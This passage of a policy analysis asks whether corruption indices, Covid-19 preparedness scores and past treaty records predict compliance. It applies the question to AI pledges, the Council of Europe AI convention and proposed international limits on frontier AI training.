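Many states were behind on these duties long before Covid-19. They were supposed to have the required capacities by 2012, but in 2014, after an extension, only 64 said they did. *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025), by the Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to Covid-19, adds that states have too rarely written the Regulations into national law.

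### Grading readiness

Every year governments score their own capacities on a WHO form, and they could easily overstate them. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, WHO added the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts take part in the scoring. More than 100 countries have volunteered for one. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* includes the caveat that countries that volunteered may differ from those that did not.

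The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries whether they volunteer or not. NTI and the Economist Intelligence Unit, which also produced the nuclear security index that Conroy used, built it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It has six categories:

- preventing the release or emergence of pathogens
- detecting and reporting outbreaks
- responding quickly
- the health system
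- compliance with international norms
- the "risk environment", which includes political stability, government effectiveness and inequality

For the first Global Health Security Index, researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the 60 richest countries averaged only 51.9.

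The United States came first in the GHS Index with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The United States also ranked first in four of the six categories, including compliance with international norms, but 19th for its risk environment. The index's *United States* profile gives the country 100 for emergency planning and 0 for practising its plans.

The table's index scores and deaths come from Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. The CPI scores are for 2019.

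| Country | Preparedness score, 2019 (world rank) | CPI score, 2019 | Covid-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 (1) | 69 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 (2) | 77 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 (3) | 82 | 326 |
| Australia | 75.5 (4) | 77 | 4 |
| South Korea | 70.2 (9) | 59 | 5 |
| Japan | 59.8 (21) | 73 | 6 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 (35) | 87 | 4 |

Britain and Australia had the same corruption score and nearly the same preparedness score, yet by mid-May 2020 Britain had recorded almost 130 times as many deaths per head. The gap in these early figures later narrowed, but neither score would have helped anyone predict in January which country would have fewer deaths per head.

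### The first tests

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 mostly rich countries by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. Countries placed higher in the preparedness index tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. In the averaged ranking, the United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last.

Bad data partly explains this finding. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124 per cent, which is impossible. Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain had rates below half a per cent, which must mean that nobody had properly counted the recoveries. The recovery rate made up a quarter of each country's result.

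Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, used deaths per million and found a similar result. Deaths correlated with the index at 0.31 and with the external evaluations at 0.37, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The two scores correlated closely with each other, at 0.82, but that was not evidence that either predicted anything.

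### Old populations and uncounted deaths

Well-prepared countries are mostly rich. Rich countries count their deaths more completely and have older populations, for whom Covid-19 is far more dangerous. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed most of the puzzle to age, misclassified deaths and the virus's earlier arrival in such countries.

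The correlation between preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths also depends on when it is measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Peter Goldschmidt, 2022) tracked it across the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between preparedness and deaths per head was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths per head, as the index's makers would have hoped.

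The fullest defence of the index comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. Several of them work for organisations that produce it. To deal with undercounting they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. To deal with age they calculated, for each of 183 countries,

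mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American Covid-19 death rate at age *i* × number of people aged *i*)

The ratio is a country's excess deaths divided by the number of people who would have died there if Covid-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. A country with 3,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 2,000, has a ratio of 1.5.

Before the age correction, preparedness scores had a correlation of 0.11 with excess deaths per head, which could be due to chance. After the correction, the correlation was −0.39. Among countries with the same income, a score ten points higher was associated with an age-corrected ratio of excess deaths about 0.42 lower. The world average for this ratio was 1.79.

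This improves on the early studies, but the result depends on which death estimates are used. Most countries in Africa and much of Asia have no reliable count of deaths, so modellers estimate them. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship between preparedness scores and deaths disappeared. For countries with low preparedness scores, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues think WHO's model relies too heavily on official counts. They may be right, but the index's success still depends on estimates of unrecorded deaths.

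The age correction may also make the index look like a better predictor than it is. There is some evidence that the risk of dying rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, American rates predict too few deaths in young, poor populations, which makes the ratio of actual to predicted deaths too high in badly prepared countries.

*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises a December 2025 study that analysed islands separately from other countries. Among non-island countries, higher index scores predicted fewer excess deaths, even after adjusting for income and corruption. A country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. Among islands, the score did not predict mortality, which was much lower, averaging 59 per 100,000 compared with 193 elsewhere. The death figures come from the Global Burden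 of Disease study, which IHME leads, so this is not an independent check on the earlier result.

### The Lancet analysis of 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) also used IHME's estimates but reached a much less favourable conclusion. Their paper, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, appeared in *The Lancet* under the group name COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators and covered January 2020 to September 2021.

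The researchers treated the infection rate and the share of infected people who died as separate outcomes, because a country can be good at stopping a virus and bad at treating patients. They adjusted infection rates for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income, and death rates for age, body weight, smoking and several other factors. Then they tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time, against the differences that remained. With so many tests, one or two would probably pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck, so they required a p-value below 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018.

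The preparedness index, the external evaluations and all their components failed the test for both outcomes. Trust in government and people's trust in one another both passed the test for infections.

| Measure | Share of the variation in infections explained | Fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7 to 17.8) |
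| Trust in other people | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4) |

Less corruption was also associated with fewer infections. The association was smaller than for trust but still statistically significant. The corruption measure combined the CPI with a rating of public-sector corruption from Varieties of Democracy, which is itself one of the CPI's sources. People in less corrupt countries cut their movements more, judging by smartphone data, and in the richer half of the world more of them got vaccinated. Neither trust nor corruption was clearly related to the share of infected people who died. Age alone accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in that share.

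The last column of the table is based on the assumption that trust lowers infection rates, which a comparison of countries at one time cannot establish. Some of the trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, when people had already seen how their government was handling the pandemic. More corrupt countries also tend to have less trust, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure separately, so the link they found between corruption and infections may reflect differences in trust. The infection figures are model estimates, and range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan.

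About 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation treats the two kinds of trust as independent. Bollyky and colleagues point out that Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic rank low for preparedness but had low infection and fatality rates. All three also scored below 35 on the 2019 CPI, so predictions based on corruption scores would have been wrong about them too.

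### General scores and specialised checklists

The two camps disagree partly about how to allow for wealth. Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, who include several of the Lancet team, argued in a 2024 letter, *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, that such tests must account properly for national income. Ledesma and colleagues published a reply.

In Ledesma's study, the index's least medical category, the risk environment, predicted mortality best. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.25 for detecting outbreaks. It was also the only category that still predicted lower mortality when the study used estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. Within this category, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60. Boyd and colleagues also found that the risk environment was the strongest category outside islands. Rose, Paterra and colleagues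 (2021), an earlier study by members of the index's team, linked lower perceived corruption to fewer excess deaths.

Conroy's test included corruption in both the predictor and the outcome. That problem does not arise here because the outcome is deaths. The Lancet analysis complicates the interpretation, however, because it found no association for government effectiveness or for the risk environment as a whole.

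A general measure of how honestly and competently a country is run probably predicted Covid-19 outcomes at least as well as a detailed checklist of laboratories and plans. A checklist can record that a plan exists, but not whether a president will follow it or the public will cooperate. NTI's *Risky Business*, written to explain the American result, notes that the index used information about national capacities and left out testing by individual US states.

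*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023) questions whether failed predictions make these scores invalid. Their makers designed them to show governments which gaps to fill, and they may do that well. A negotiator who uses such a score to forecast a state's conduct is using it for a different purpose. Deaths also don't measure compliance, since a government can meet every obligation in the Regulations and still lose many people to a virus.

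### Closing the borders

One of the index's indicators gave credit to countries that had not recently restricted trade or travel because of an outbreak. In 2019 the world average on it was 97.4 out of 100, the highest for any indicator in the index. In January 2020 WHO advised against restricting travel over the new virus, but within a few months most governments had done so.

Lawyers disagree about whether these closures broke the Regulations, which allow stricter measures if a state can justify them. Either way, the high scores reflected how governments had behaved when little was at stake. In Ledesma's data, the indicator was practically unrelated to deaths.

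Ignoring the advice may also have saved lives. Boyd and colleagues credit border controls for the low mortality on islands. They cite their own comparison of 193 countries, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025), which found a strong relationship between low excess mortality and a declared policy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it. New Zealand and Britain are both islands with capable governments, but only New Zealand adopted such a policy, a difference that scores published in 2019 could not have included.

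### Late reports and the American exit

WHO first heard of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from public sources, not from a notification by the Chinese government. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but a genome became public only on 11 January, when a team of scientists released one without official permission. South Africa, by contrast, promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and dozens of countries then banned travellers from South Africa. A duty to report dangerous AI incidents would run into the same difficulty if the first state to report one suffered for it.

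The indicator for reporting under the International Health Regulations had almost no correlation (0.05) with the mortality ratio. States also neglect easier duties. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared* found that fewer than half had filed the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which are voluntary in practice, in the previous three years.

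In July 2020, nine months after the index ranked it first for compliance with international norms, the United States gave notice that it was leaving WHO. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on taking office, but President Trump restarted it on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. Leaving was not a breach, and the government gave the year's notice that Congress had required when the country joined in 1948. Congress had also required the country to pay what it owed, but WHO says it left with dues outstanding. American officials justified leaving by accusing WHO of ignoring an early warning from Taiwan.

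The US withdrawal weakened WHO, which the remaining members rely on. WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. An AI inspectorate that depended on one large contributor would face a similar risk if that contributor left. In May 2025, China promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years. The article reports that seventeen months later nobody could find a record of any payment, although a Taiwanese outlet is hardly neutral about Beijing's promises.

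## AI pledges made since 2023

Governments and companies have made promises about AI since 2023. Their record of keeping those promises is the most direct evidence of how states would treat an AI agreement, but it is short, and most of the promises are voluntary.

### Summit declarations

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on identifying AI risks and on policies to reduce them. Their declaration set no deadlines and no limits on what anyone could build, so a government could hardly break it.

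Governments agreed at Bletchley to support a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a promise specific enough to check. An interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. Governments kept this promise, though it required only some money and staff time.

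The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced more declarations, with 27 countries and the EU taking part, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain, which both score more than 20 points higher than China on the CPI, declined to. Declining to sign doesn't break a promise, however, and may be more honest than signing.

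Few governments have since imposed legal duties on the companies that build AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a company at the frontier of AI development. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which include risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

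### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Two years later the convention had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories and records one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

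The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force as of December 2026. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months later. The Dutch database listed only one ratification in late October, so the earliest the convention could take effect is February 2027.

The table groups the 20 states by their 2025 scores from Transparency International.

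| CPI score, 2025 | States that have signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or above | Norway (81), Switzerland (80), Iceland (77), Canada (75), Uruguay (73), Japan (71), United Kingdom (70) | 0 |
| 50 to 69 | United States (64), Israel (62), Georgia (50) | 0 |
| Below 50 | Armenia (46), Montenegro (46), Moldova (42), North Macedonia (40), Albania (39), Ukraine (36), Bosnia and Herzegovina (34) | 0 |
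| No score | Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino | 0 |

No state has ratified, so CPI scores can't yet help explain which states do. The EU has no score of its own, and its members' scores range from 40 for Bulgaria and Hungary to 89 for Denmark. When ratifications start, high scorers will have had more time to ratify, because the last four states to sign all score below 50.

The scores fit the pattern of who signed. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed. The four that have not are Monaco, which has no score, and Azerbaijan (30), Türkiye (31) and Serbia (33), which all score lower than every signatory that has a score. If scores and signing were unrelated, the chance that the three scored non-signatories would be the three lowest is about 1 in 455. But Serbia scores only one point below Bosnia, which signed, and governments that restrict civil liberties have their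 own reasons to avoid a treaty about human rights and democracy.

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe also helped to negotiate the text, and five of them have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Their average score is 69. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not signed, and their average is 45, although Australia's 76 is higher than any of the five signatories' scores. Schwab and colleagues point out that no state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia, including China, negotiated the treaty.

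Even a state that ratifies the convention won't have to do much. The text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, so existing laws may be enough. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. A secret military training run would therefore fall outside it. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining, but no international inspectors check the reports.

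The EU has declared that it will meet its duties concerning private companies through its AI Act, which it had already passed. The EU's ratification of the treaty is a good example of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, where a government accepts a treaty that requires little beyond what it was already doing.

Switzerland is taking longer because it wants to change its laws first. The government decided in February 2025 to ratify and signed the next month, but it will not consult on a draft law until spring 2027, according to the Swiss communications office's page *Artificial Intelligence* (OFCOM, 2026). Counting only ratifications would rank Switzerland level with a state that signed and did nothing more. Powell and Staton's work on the torture convention suggests that the delay could even be a good sign, since governments whose courts will hold them to a treaty have more reason to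 be careful about ratifying.

### Why signatories fail to ratify

Arms control treaties have a longer history of signatures without ratification. *Signed but Not Sealed*, a 2026 study by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues published by Uppsala University, used a database of 128 arms control agreements to look for the causes. It measured this as the share of signatories that had not ratified, which was 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty.

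The study tested whether the share of signatories that failed to ratify an agreement depended on how many kinds of verification it had, whether it had procedures for handling violations and disputes, and whether it was between two states or many. None of these had a statistically significant effect. If anything, the share was slightly lower for agreements with more verification, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants inspections in an AI agreement.

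This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The work came out of a two-day research event, and the article gives no coefficients or margins of error, so readers cannot tell exactly how large an effect the test could have missed. It could have missed a fairly large one, because most of the gap is in a handful of agreements. Counting verification mechanisms is also a crude way to measure intrusiveness, since one surprise inspection can be more intrusive than several written reports. And negotiators usually drop terms that important states reject, so the designs most likely to deter states may never reach the signing stage.

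The data also have problems. The Iran nuclear deal is listed with a ratification gap of 100 per cent, although its negotiators designed it not to need ratification. According to a note at the end of the article, UN records now show that 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories have yet to ratify it, which makes the gap about 17 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the real cause, but did not test this. They rely on earlier research and individual cases, mostly American. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, and President Trump withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019, a year after leaving the Iran deal. They explain China's behavior differently, pointing to strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries.

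Domestic politics is still a plausible explanation for whether states ratify, and it fits the AI convention. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, but Trump has since rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, so American ratification looks unlikely. The study supports only the conclusion that nobody has yet found a treaty design that reliably gets signatories to ratify. It also doesn't cover whether states comply after ratifying, and many states that ratified the torture convention continued to torture people.

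### The White House pledges

Companies have made more specific promises than governments have. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

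In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two team members scored every company separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

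The average score was 53.3 per cent. The company scores printed in the text average 52.5, but the paper's other averages all fit if Adobe scored 50 per cent and the 36.7 beside its name is a misprint. The paper also gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 in the results. The 22.9 must be wrong, because eleven companies got no points and the other five got at most two out of three each, so the total cannot exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8 per cent.

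The 53 per cent average measures published evidence of compliance, though Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe it as compliance itself. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some may have kept promises without saying so. But the scoring was generous in places. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, and leaving out those marks would lower the average to about 50 per cent.

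Companies did best on promises that already served their interests. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Fourteen of the 16 companies are based in the United States and so share its CPI score of 64, but their scores in the study range from 13.3 per cent (Apple) to 83.3 per cent (OpenAI). If Adobe's score is corrected to 50, differences among the American companies make up about 93 per cent of the variation in the study. Cohere, from Canada, scored 43 per cent and Stability AI, from Britain, scored 37 per cent. Both are below the American average of 55 per cent, although their countries have better corruption scores. A national score can't account for a 70-point spread within one country,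 though two companies are too few to judge Canada or Britain.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, separates high scorers from low scorers much better. Its six members averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies 40.7. The Forum's guidance may have helped, but its members are also large developers, whose work the commitments were written for. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 44.6 for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the promises better. If so, this is the selection effect again, and the scores are weak evidence of whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour.

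It is also unclear which models the promises covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the best models then available, such as GPT-4, so a company with weaker models had promised almost nothing. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

### The Seoul safety commitments

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

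This promise required each company to publish a document by a deadline, so anyone could check whether it had appeared. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, and named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. The evaluation group METR checked only whether a company had published a framework at all. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

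| Country | CPI score, 2025 | Published a framework | Did not, or only in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75 | Cohere | |
| United Arab Emirates | 69 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | 66 | | Mistral AI |
| United States | 64 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection AI, IBM (in part) |
| South Korea | 63 | Naver | Samsung (in part) |
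| China | 43 | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, which fits the idea that companies from countries with low scores are more likely to break promises. But France's only signatory had not published one either, and in three countries some signatories had published while others had not, so much depends on the company. For example, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi, but only G42 published a framework. Three Chinese companies are also too few to separate the effect of corruption from other possible reasons, such as whether their customers and regulators cared about a promise made to the British and South Korean governments.

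A company's own record may be a slightly better predictor. Ten companies made both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Inflection had the lowest White House score among them and was the only one that had published nothing for Seoul. That may not mean much, because Microsoft hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and the company stopped competing to build the most advanced models. IBM had only a partial framework but a higher White House score than Nvidia or Cohere, which both published frameworks.

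Publishing a framework takes a company a few months of staff time, but keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous model could cost it far more. That promise is the closest any of these pledges comes to the limits an AI agreement might impose. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders have little chance of catching a breach.

Some companies have also written exceptions into their pledges. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Simmons found that governments were much more likely to break the currency rule when their neighbours did. Under clauses like OpenAI's, a lapse could similarly spread from one AI company to the next without any of them technically breaking a promise.

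## Scoring the states an AI agreement would bind

An AI agreement would depend far more on some states than on others, because most of the computing power for advanced AI is in two countries. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

A few other states matter because they supply chips, chipmaking machines or sites for data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States as the most competitive countries for data centres, and finds that companies value getting a site running quickly more than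 cheap electricity.

The table covers nine states that have much of the computing power, leading developers or important suppliers. The scores come from Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*. The margins are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| State | CPI score, 2025 | Position under the NPT | Notable exits | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 ± 4.3 | Nuclear-armed party | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Iran deal, INF missile treaty, Paris agreement (twice), WHO | 72% of computing power, most leading developers |
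| China | 43 ± 2.1 | Nuclear-armed party since 1992 | None from a major arms control treaty | About 10% of computing power, leading open models |
| United Kingdom | 70 ± 2.6 | Nuclear-armed party | European Union | Google DeepMind's headquarters |
| France | 66 ± 3.0 | Nuclear-armed party since 1992 | NATO's military command, 1966 to 2009 | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | 63 ± 2.5 | Non-nuclear party, undeclared experiments | Suspended a military pact with North Korea in 2024 | Memory chips |
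| Japan | 71 ± 4.1 | Non-nuclear party | International Whaling Commission | Chip materials and machinery |
| Taiwan | 68 ± 2.8 | Ratified in 1970, but most states no longer treat it as a party | Shut out of most treaties since 1971 | Makes almost all leading AI chips |
| Netherlands | 78 ± 3.9 | Non-nuclear party | Energy Charter Treaty | Chip-printing machines |
| UAE | 69 ± 3.7 | Non-nuclear party | Planned Gulf currency union | Large data centres |

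### How little the scores separate them

Seven of the nine states score between 63 and 71 on the Corruption Perceptions Index. The interval around the American score overlaps with those of all the other states except the Netherlands and China, so for most of these states the index gives a negotiator little reason to trust one more than another.

China is the only one of the nine that scores below 50, and most of the index's sources rate it more corrupt than the United States. Of the seven sources that rated both countries, five put the United States at least 16 points ahead. The other two are surveys of business executives. IMD's gave the United States 51 and China 48, and PERC's gave the United States 37 and China 42. PERC had different executives judge each country, perhaps by different standards. Even so, the American score is the least certain of the nine, with sources ranging from 37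 to 85.

The UAE scores five points higher than the United States, although it is a federation of monarchies without competitive national elections. Transparency International calculates that non-democratic regimes average 32 and full democracies 71, so the UAE is an exception. It also warns that where such governments control corruption from the top, without independent oversight, they can reverse their progress "overnight when political interests shift". A negotiator could rely on the UAE's officials only as long as its rulers wanted them to enforce the rules.

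Records under the Non-Proliferation Treaty separate the nine even less. The IAEA's Board has never found any of them in non-compliance. About 3 per cent of parties have been found in non-compliance, so nine picked at random would all have clean records about three times in four. Taiwan and South Korea each gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme under pressure from the United States, their protector. If that pattern held for AI, their compliance would depend heavily on whether the United States still wanted the agreement.

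The Netherlands has the best score in the table, but it was the source of one of the worst leaks in nuclear history. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor's files and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. The first corruption index came two decades later, but its questions would not have picked up the danger. AI companies face a similar risk with model weights, which a thief can copy in hours.

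The United States has left more major agreements this century than any of the other states scored here. A planner would worry most about the United States when judging by exits and about China when judging by corruption scores, but an agreement would need both countries.

### What the proposed agreements would require

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. They argue that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up after only about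 six months.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the draft would have banned its training run. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored building.

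A rough calculation shows how the chip rule supports the training limits. Suppose that each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. A hidden cluster of 16 would then take

10<sup>22</sup> / (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the monitored level

10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years, to reach the ban

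Small hidden clusters would therefore be slow to do much harm, but larger ones would not. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. A single cluster with one per cent of that middle number could perform more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two days.

The draft would also restrict research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The coalition would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment, put sanctions on states that refused to cooperate, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet, and that the agreement would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information to inspectors.

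Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO cap the computing power used for training and cannot switch off one another's chips. A state's main reason to comply would then be the damage that a violation would do to its reputation. Finke recommends that the agreement have a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

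Finke's four-month notice period is roughly how long the fastest large data centre took to build, and is meant to give the parties time to respond if a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. It is shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the 86 agreements that an earlier study examined. A short period makes joining less risky for a cautious government, but it also helps a government that intends to leave. That government could plan its new data centres before giving notice and start building on the day it left, or earlier if it was willing to cheat.

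The next table lists the main duties in these proposals and what compliance with each would mostly depend on. The division is a judgement, and the categories can overlap. For example, a favoured company could persuade ministers to call off an honest inspector.

| Duty | Mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Find and register existing AI chips | Honest and competent officials |
| Approve and monitor medium-sized training runs | Honest and competent officials |
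| Stop chip smuggling | Honest and competent officials |
| Keep companies below the training limit | Officials, and leaders willing to restrain their own companies |
| Stop forbidden research | Officials, and leaders willing to restrain their own scientists |
| Run no secret state project | Leaders |
| Let foreign inspectors in | Leaders |
| Punish other states' violations | Leaders |
| Stay in the agreement | Leaders |

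Corruption scores are most relevant to the first three duties, which resemble the work of the customs officers and licensing staff in Conroy's study. Officials with these duties would face heavy pressure to take bribes, because holding up a licence could cost a data centre's owner a great deal of money. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre, a modest size by current standards, more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime.

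A national score can also hide differences between levels of government. The CPI, for example, gives China one score for both central and local government. In the 2010s, local officials in northern China under-reported pollution and disabled air-quality monitors to protect their factories, and this changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials who see an AI company as a source of growth may protect it in the same way, even if the leadership in Beijing wants to comply with an agreement.

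The agreement's survival would depend on the last four duties in the table, but the scores are of little use in predicting whether states would keep them. The Iran deal failed over two of these duties, when the United States left and Iran later restricted inspections.

### Companies, accidents and hidden progress

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that private companies do much of the work in AI, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. These three differences also make it harder to predict compliance from scores and treaty records.

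Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American and so share one corruption score, although American companies differed widely in how well they documented keeping their White House pledges. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. If one of these developers broke a training limit in a rented data centre in the UAE, the developer, the owner of the chips and two governments could each blame the others.

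The index is designed to measure corruption inside a country's public sector, so it also excludes what the country's companies do abroad. In 2025 the US government temporarily froze enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans American companies from bribing foreign officials, and then weakened it. Transparency International calls this a dangerous signal. The change could matter a good deal to an inspectorate in a country where American companies were building data centres.

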